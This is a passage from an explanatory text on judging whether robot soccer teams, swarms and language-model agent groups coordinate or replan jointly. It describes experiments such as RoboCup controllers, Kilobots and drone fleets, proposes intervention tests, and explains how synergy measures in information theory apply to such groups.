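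The learned robot's fluent movement can mislead in the same way. In tests with the ball 1.5 m away, it kicked after about 1.5 seconds from every direction. A rule-based system from another leading team took about 2 seconds when the robot faced the goal and 5 seconds when the goal was behind it, because it first had to line up with the ball. The learned robot looks more purposeful because it reacts faster and merges the kick with its last step.

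The controller was one module in the software of a Tsinghua University team that won two championships in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*, reports that the team won again the following year. This controller has no information about the other players, so if such a team passes or swaps roles, another part of the software must be responsible.

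Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a player that does respond to opponents. The company trained it in simulation against recent versions of itself for the equivalent of 140 years, with scoring as the only objective. The player learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, and Skild then transferred it to a physical humanoid. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), the player practised dribbling and kicking with separate rewards and human examples before self-play.

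To shield the ball, a player must account for the opponent's position. But a one-on-one match has no teammates, so it cannot test cooperation. Humanoids Daily also reports early signs of passing in four-player games, though neither account includes measurements of the passing. Skild says it will explore social behaviour in larger teams in its next release.

*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) presents learned teamwork in physical four-legged robots with two levels of control. The lower level has learned skills such as walking, dribbling and kicking. The upper level learned team play through training matches, which gave rise to coordinated passing and interception. The paper calls the upper level a strategic planning policy, but that name does not establish whether it compares sequences of skills.

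### A teammate that stops or plays differently

Liu and colleagues' players always had a copy of themselves as a partner, both in training and in the passing task, which made the partner unusually predictable. If the network tends to run to the right wing after winning the ball, the passer can learn to kick to the right, and this will work until it gets a partner with a different habit. Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations, and pairing players from different ones would be an easy way to test how much of the teamwork depended on such habits.

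An observer can test physical robots in a similar way with a passer, a receiver, a third teammate and a defender. Someone steers the receiver remotely, and the passer's software stays as it is. The receiver starts on a randomly chosen wing and runs forward. In half the trials, it stops about a second before the passer is ready to kick. The observer films from above and records the ball's direction and speed immediately after the kick, before the receiver can correct a bad pass.

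Suppose the receiver runs at 1 m/s and the ball takes two seconds to arrive. The passer should aim 2 m ahead of the receiver if it is running and at its feet if it is standing still. If the passer still aims 2 m ahead after the receiver has stopped, it is probably following a fixed play or a habit.

Adjusting the pass is weaker evidence of planning. B-Human's robots should also do it, because their formulas use the receiver's latest position, and so should a reactive policy if teammates often stopped or fell during its training. To test for prediction, the observer can adapt the devaluation test. The passer first watches another robot play with a new teammate that never controls a ball arriving on its left. The new teammate then joins the passer in the usual set-up, and the observer scores only the first pass. In control runs, the passer watches a new teammate that handles the ball equally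 well on both sides.

If the first pass goes to the good side, the passer has probably used what it saw to predict how a pass would end. This could still be one robot's private plan, whereas a joint plan should also change what the third player does. If that player was going to receive the next pass from the left, it should move, before the ball does, to a place that the new teammate can reach from its right.

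| Mechanism | The receiver stops before the kick | First pass to a teammate with a weak left side | Third player in that trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed play | The ball goes to the usual spot | Same pass as before | Same run as before |
| Roles and written formulas | The passer aims at the receiver's new position or chooses someone else | Same pass, unless the formula includes the receiver's skill | Follows its own position rules |
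| Learned reactions | The passer adjusts if training included similar stops; otherwise it may aim where a copy of itself would have run | Same pass at first | Same run at first |
| Joint plan | The passer aims at the new position or chooses someone else | The ball goes to the good side | Changes its run before the ball moves |

The second test needs a robot that can remember a teammate. The Tsinghua controller has one second of history and no information about other players, so it would fail however good its decisions were. The observer should also check that the passer can kick accurately enough to choose a side, for example by having it aim at two marked targets.

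The remotely steered receiver has to send the same kind of messages as a normal teammate. B-Human's robots combine what they see of their teammates with the positions they receive, and conflicting information could spoil a pass for reasons unrelated to planning. If the receiver sends nothing, the software may also treat it as missing, in which case the team leaves its least important position empty and the neighbouring players cover larger areas. To a spectator, this rearrangement would look much like a joint plan, although programmers had written the rule beforehand.

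Removing the goalkeeper from a B-Human team shows that its robots are following a fixed rule. The software assigns that role by player number and never gives it to an outfield player, so the robots carry on playing in front of an empty goal. A team that predicted the consequences of an empty goal would probably send someone back, at least when the opponents had the ball.

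## Judging coordination in swarms

Each B-Human robot works out positions for its whole team. The members of a swarm, a large group of fairly simple robots, may have information only about what their nearest neighbours are doing, yet the group can still form a line, search a building or close a gap. The group may have no plan, or it may follow one that is stored on a central computer or that several robots agreed on by exchanging messages.

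### Order without a plan

The best-known example comes from computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path. Every simulated bird follows three rules: avoid collisions with its neighbours, match their velocity, and move towards the centre of the birds nearby. According to SIGGRAPH's teaching page on this work, also titled *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, each rule produces an acceleration, and the program averages the three after weighting them by priority.

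Suppose a bird on the edge of the flock is too close to a neighbour. Collision avoidance gives 4 m/s² outwards with a weight of 3, centring gives 1 m/s² inwards with a weight of 1, and velocity matching gives zero with a weight of 1. The bird accelerates outwards at the weighted average, (3 × 4 − 1 × 1 + 0)/5 = 2.2 m/s².

Each bird in such a flock follows a hand-written reactive policy, and nothing in the program represents the flock's shape or a decision to split. When the flock meets an obstacle, it can split and pass on both sides, as if it had decided to divide. Most birds in either half still have much the same surroundings as before, so they carry on as they were.

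In 2014, a Harvard team programmed 1,024 physical robots to assemble into two different shapes using local rules. Each shape took about 12 hours. The robots, called Kilobots, are about 3 cm across and shuffle over a table on vibrating motors. A Kilobot can exchange messages only with robots within 10 cm, and it can measure a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

A person places four "seed" robots where the shape should form. Robots on the outside of the waiting group then move along its edge until they reach the seeds. Each one calculates its position from its distances to at least three robots whose positions are already established. Once inside the shape, it stops when it is about to leave or when it reaches a stationary robot in the same layer, so the shape fills layer by layer.

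Every Kilobot carries a picture of the finished shape, so, unlike Reynolds's birds, each one represents the goal. But no robot has a list of which robot goes where or in what order. Michael Rubenstein, a member of the Kilobot team, described a more advanced ability in National Geographic's *a swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*. He said he would like robots that form a bridge when they reach water, without first receiving a picture of one, and called this "a whole other level of intelligence".

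The Kilobots also use scripted behaviour to recover from faults. A stuck robot has no sensor that detects the problem directly, but its program can detect it because the robot's distances to its neighbours stop changing as they should. The program then resets the motors and tries again, or signals to the other robots to go round. When about 100 Kilobots formed the same rectangle ten times, they packed themselves differently each time, so a swarm's arrangement can vary between runs without the robots reconsidering anything.

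### Learned strategies and discussed plans

Swarm members can also learn to work together. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated players at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in teams. The players went through six phases of strategy that nobody had programmed. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. Each new strategy put pressure on the other team to adapt.

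The two hide-and-seek teams adapted over the course of training. This can look like rethinking a plan, but it doesn't show that any player changed its plan during a game. A hider that fetches a box may be reacting to the scene in a way it learned during training.

More recent groups run on language models, which can discuss a plan in words. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can coordinate under the same limits as a natural swarm. In its benchmark, SwarmBench, each agent in a simulated grid world sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it and can send short, anonymous messages to nearby agents. By default, it remembers only its last five observations. Thirteen models attempted each of five tasks five times: chasing prey, synchronising, foraging, flocking and moving a heavy obstacle.

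No model did best on every task, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored at all on moving the obstacle. Agents crowded into traffic jams, formed clusters that shared nothing with the rest, or lost track of the nest. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities, but the failures show what to look for.

In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in simulated homes and a simulated hospital. Three robots, each with its own camera view and usually some private information, exchange messages for ten rounds and then vote on whether to go ahead with a task. In one case, the robots must decide whether to serve a sandwich. One robot knows that fruit with black dots is spoiled, but only another robot can see the tomato.

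Five models averaged 75% correct decisions in the kitchen, 61% in the living room and 49% in the bedroom, where the robots also had to search for information. A team that always voted to hold back would score 50%. In the kitchen, 62% of the wrong decisions came from runs in which a robot never shared information the team needed. A long discussion is therefore weak evidence of a joint plan, because it may leave out facts the plan would depend on.

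The researchers also gave every robot all the images and private information in the living room. Accuracy rose from 55% to 100% for GPT-5.6 luna and from 60% to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator can use the same control to tell whether a group fails because its members reason badly or communicate badly.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues then had the robots follow a procedure called HUDDLE. The robots ask about gaps in their knowledge, share what they have, judge each condition of the task as satisfied, failed or unknown, and only then vote. If they need more information, they draw up an ordered plan for getting it, and each robot announces its action before taking it so that the others can object. HUDDLE raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which had almost solved the household tasks without it, gained 8 and 17 points in the harder version of the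 hospital. As with LEAF-Lite, any conclusion about reflection applies to the models and the written procedure together.

### Where the replanning happens

In July 2026, Boero reported in *Bluffant, Airbus a fait voler des drones autonomes capables de "penser" en équipe* that Airbus had flown drones that could "think" as a team by sharing one AI in real time. This description could mean that one computer replans for all the drones, that the drones agree on a new plan, or that each drone replans for itself. Recent experiments include all three designs, and a spectator could easily mistake one for another.

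In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran two drones, four ground vehicles and two legged robots in a 16 × 14 m model of an industrial plant. Seven minutes into a ten-minute trial, a ground vehicle that was fighting a fire detected an injured person. No robot in its group could carry out the rescue, so the system passed the task to another group. That group received a new sequence of steps about ten seconds later and began the rescue once its own fire was out.

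The fleet changed its plan for a reason, but the robots didn't do the replanning. A central workstation ordered the tasks and divided them among three groups. Language models on the operators' tablets split each task into steps, which the robots carried out with prepared actions and their own path planners. Each operator intervened 16 times on average. In a separate comparison, the plan-quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 when the researchers removed the human checks. An evaluator who says this swarm replans has to count the workstation, tablets and operators as part of it.

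Central control can be even harder to spot. In *Assignment-Free Swarm Navigation via Adaptive Target-Field Planning and Mean-Shift Exploration* (2026), three wheeled robots twice changed from a triangle to a line to get past obstacles, then re-formed the triangle. Twelve cameras tracked the robots and one computer calculated all their movements, though they seemed to be making room for one another.

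Robots can also share a plan that only one of them computes. *C²-Explorer* (2026) describes drones that explore a building together. In each group of drones in radio contact, the lowest-numbered one becomes a temporary host. The host divides up the unexplored areas and sends each drone an ordered list of tasks. Each drone checks its list and accepts or rejects it, and the new plan takes effect only if all accept.

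Local replanning usually concerns paths. The four outdoor drones in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) computed their movements onboard and located themselves with laser scanners. In the same work, 15 smaller drones flew indoors using an external tracking system. *SwarmNxt* (2026) had six drones start in a circle and swap places through the middle. Its planner predicts the next 1.2 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. That is long enough to plan a way round another drone, but not to plan which drone should search which room.

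The evaluator should also check which part of a claim was tested on physical robots. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) describes language-model planners that replan when a checking program predicts that two robots will come too close. In its drone tests, only one physical drone flew, and the coordination between two drones took place in simulation.

### Four tests

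After identifying which computers take part, the evaluator can run the tests in order from least to most intrusive. Suppose eight drones are searching a warehouse.

An evaluator can remove or replace a member of the swarm, for example by switching off one drone without telling the others. If the rest fill the gap, that is weak evidence of a plan, because local rules can produce the same result. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) describes a simulated swarm in which each drone broadcasts a claim to its place. When half the drones vanish, their broadcasts stop. Once their claims fade, the survivors move to any vacant place that is more important than their own. The survivors restored 90% of the most important part of the formation in 96% of runs. A rival method, in which drones bid for places, repaired the formation faster, in a median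 of 128 time steps instead of 186.

The flocking controller in *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) changes the formation from a square to a triangle when one of four drones drops out, although the physical flights used only two or three drones.

A more informative test varies how much work the missing drone had left. In half the trials, the evaluator removes a drone that has finished its area, and in the other half, the evaluator removes one at the same spot that has barely begun. Drones that follow a rule only for filling gaps respond the same way in both cases. A group with a joint plan should reassign the unfinished area and otherwise leave the plan unchanged. The evaluator can also replace a drone with one that looks the same but cannot do part of the job.

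The evaluator can test whether a central computer organises the repair by cutting the link to it just before removing the drone. *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (2026) points out that a centrally controlled group has to wait for its controller even when a suitable replacement is nearby.

An evaluator can cut or scramble the messages between robots, but scrambling is the better test because cutting can have side effects. The simulated drones treat silence as a sign that a neighbour has gone, and Kilobots measure distance by the brightness of the infrared messages they receive, so they could not locate one another without them. Both groups would break up, though neither has a joint plan. To scramble the messages, the evaluator keeps their number and timing the same but swaps their contents between senders, or replaces them with messages from an earlier run.

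In *Waggle-Dance-Inspired Multi-UAV Recruitment with RGB and Synthetic Event Vision* (2026), researchers blacked out the camera through which one of three drones received its messages. That drone did no work, and the other two finished only their own shares. The roster was fixed and still included the drone that had lost its input. The messages clearly controlled the work, but the group did not redivide it when one drone stopped working.

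Messages can also influence individuals without helping the group. Ruan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each SwarmBench agent's next action. On several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its action better than what it could see. Yet the group's success was only weakly related to the content of the messages and more closely related to how the agents moved. These are correlations, so scrambling the messages would test more directly whether they have an effect.

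An evaluator can test for joint planning by changing the goal midway through a search. The evaluator tells only one drone that the search has shifted to the north end, then records when each of the others changes course. If the drones follow local rules, the change should spread from neighbour to neighbour or not at all. If they plan jointly, drones that have sensed nothing new should take on different parts of the new search soon after a message reaches them.

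In a plant simulated by Chen and colleagues, a drone found a water source closer to a fire than the one a ground vehicle was heading for. A central program redirected the vehicle, which cut the job from 40 seconds to 23. Because the program made this change, the result is evidence of a group plan but not of planning by the vehicle.

A pause is a poor sign of joint replanning. *CC-OPI* (2026) notes that some methods stop the whole swarm until all members agree on new tasks. Its own method treats a new task like any other local event, and the swarm keeps moving.

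If the drones share an explicit plan, the evaluator can edit it, much as in the tests that overwrite a robot's stated reasoning. In a system like C²-Explorer, the evaluator could swap two drones' task lists before the host sends them out. If the drones then search each other's areas, the plan controls what they do.

The evaluator can test for reflection by inserting a fault into the plan, such as sending a drone to a room that another drone has just found locked. A fixed check might reject the whole plan, and the host might then send out the same plan again. A group that reflects should identify the locked room as the problem, change that part of the plan and keep the rest. As a control, the evaluator inserts a different fault, such as a task that needs more battery than the drone has left. This fault should lead to a different change.

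| Test | Local rules | Learned reactions | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member disappears | Nearby members fill the gap, whatever work the missing one had left | The group adjusts if training included similar losses | The response depends on the unfinished work, and distant members may change tasks |
| Someone scrambles the messages | No change if members only sense one another; wrong positions or spacing if the rules use messages | Individual actions change if training taught members to use messages | Members duplicate some tasks and miss others |
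| One member learns of a new goal | The change spreads between neighbours or not at all | A familiar response if goals moved in training | Members that sensed nothing new take on tasks that fit together |
| Someone edits the plan | There is no plan to edit | Any plan would be in the networks' internal activity | Members follow the edit, and a reflective group corrects a faulty one |

As with single robots, the evaluator should choose losses and goals that the training didn't include.

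### Measuring coordination

An evaluator who can't intervene may have only a recording of how the swarm's members moved. Similar movement alone doesn't show coordination. If two drones each fly forwards 90% of the time, independently of each other, they will do the same thing 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so a match of 84% would be very weak evidence of coordination.

The evaluator finds this baseline in real data by shifting one drone's record in time by many different amounts and comparing it with the other drone's record each time. Shifting preserves the patterns within each drone's behaviour but removes any moment-to-moment connection between the two. If the original records match much better than the shifted ones, something connects the drones.

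The connection between two drones' movements may still come from a shared circumstance, such as a gust of wind that makes both turn at once. Shifting the records in time removes this connection too, so the gust would look like coordination. A better control is to repeat the flight with fans that switch on to the same schedule, then compare drone A's record from one flight with drone B's from another. Those two drones could not have responded to each other, so any match between their records comes from their habits and the wind.

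Even a genuine connection may just mean that one drone copies the other. A more specific measure is synergy, the information that members carry only jointly. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the information two sources give about an outcome has four parts:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

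Redundant information is available from either source alone. Synergistic information is available only from both together.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each chooses the north or the south side with equal probability. They block each other if they choose the same side and pass if they choose different sides. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which the outcome depends only on whether two inputs differ. The information that a source X gives about an outcome Y is

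I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Beforehand, the robots are equally likely to pass or block each other, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

| What the evaluator knows | Chance that they pass | Remaining uncertainty | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A chose north | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
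| Robot B chose south | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A chose north and B chose south | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Neither robot's choice alone gives any information about the outcome, so the redundant and unique parts are zero and the whole bit is synergistic. If B always copied A and the outcome was which side they used, either robot's choice alone would give the full bit, so that bit would be redundant and the synergy would be zero.

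The number of possible combinations grows so fast with swarm size that the full calculation becomes impractical for six or more members. Researchers therefore usually measure pairs or triplets, or use a simpler score.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all follow the same strategy, they get stuck. For example, if the target is 203, the total is too low when all ten guess 20 and too high when all ten guess 21, so they can succeed only if some guess differently from others.

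Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a different invented personality, and 200 in which the agents also had to think about what the others might do. One of the tests compares how well the group's error V predicts its next error with how well the individual agents' guesses X predict it:

score = I(V now; V next) − sum of I(each X now; V next).

If the group's error gives 0.6 bits about the next error and each of the ten agents gives 0.04 bits, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A positive score suggests that the group carries information its members don't carry separately. A negative score doesn't rule this out, because the sum counts information more than once when several agents share it.

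The combined results showed synergy under all three sets of instructions when compared with shuffled data. The evidence from individual groups was weaker. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on this score, and about 32% passed it on a measure of synergy between pairs. Only the groups told to think about the other agents showed a clear link between what three agents did together and the group's next error. However, the rate at which groups found the target did not differ significantly across the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better.

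All ten agents also receive the same feedback, so they tend to lower or raise their guesses together. Riedl therefore tried two baselines. In a finer-grained analysis of the pairs, one baseline removed a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses, and synergy appeared with plain instructions and with personalities, but not in the groups told to think about others. The other baseline subtracted the behaviour of simple simulated players who responded to the feedback and ignored one another, and synergy appeared only in the groups told to think about others. Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and attributes the first result to sparse data. Even so, an evaluator should choose the baseline before seeing the results, since the choice can reverse the conclusion.

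Synergy also doesn't establish reflection. Riedl notes that it can arise in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. For example, each robot in the corridor could have chosen its side by tossing a coin. Neither would have predicted anything or responded to the other, but the synergy would still be 1 bit, because it comes from the way the corridor combines their choices. If the robots instead agreed on a plan in which A always goes north and B always goes south, they would pass every time, but the synergy would be zero because the outcome would never vary.
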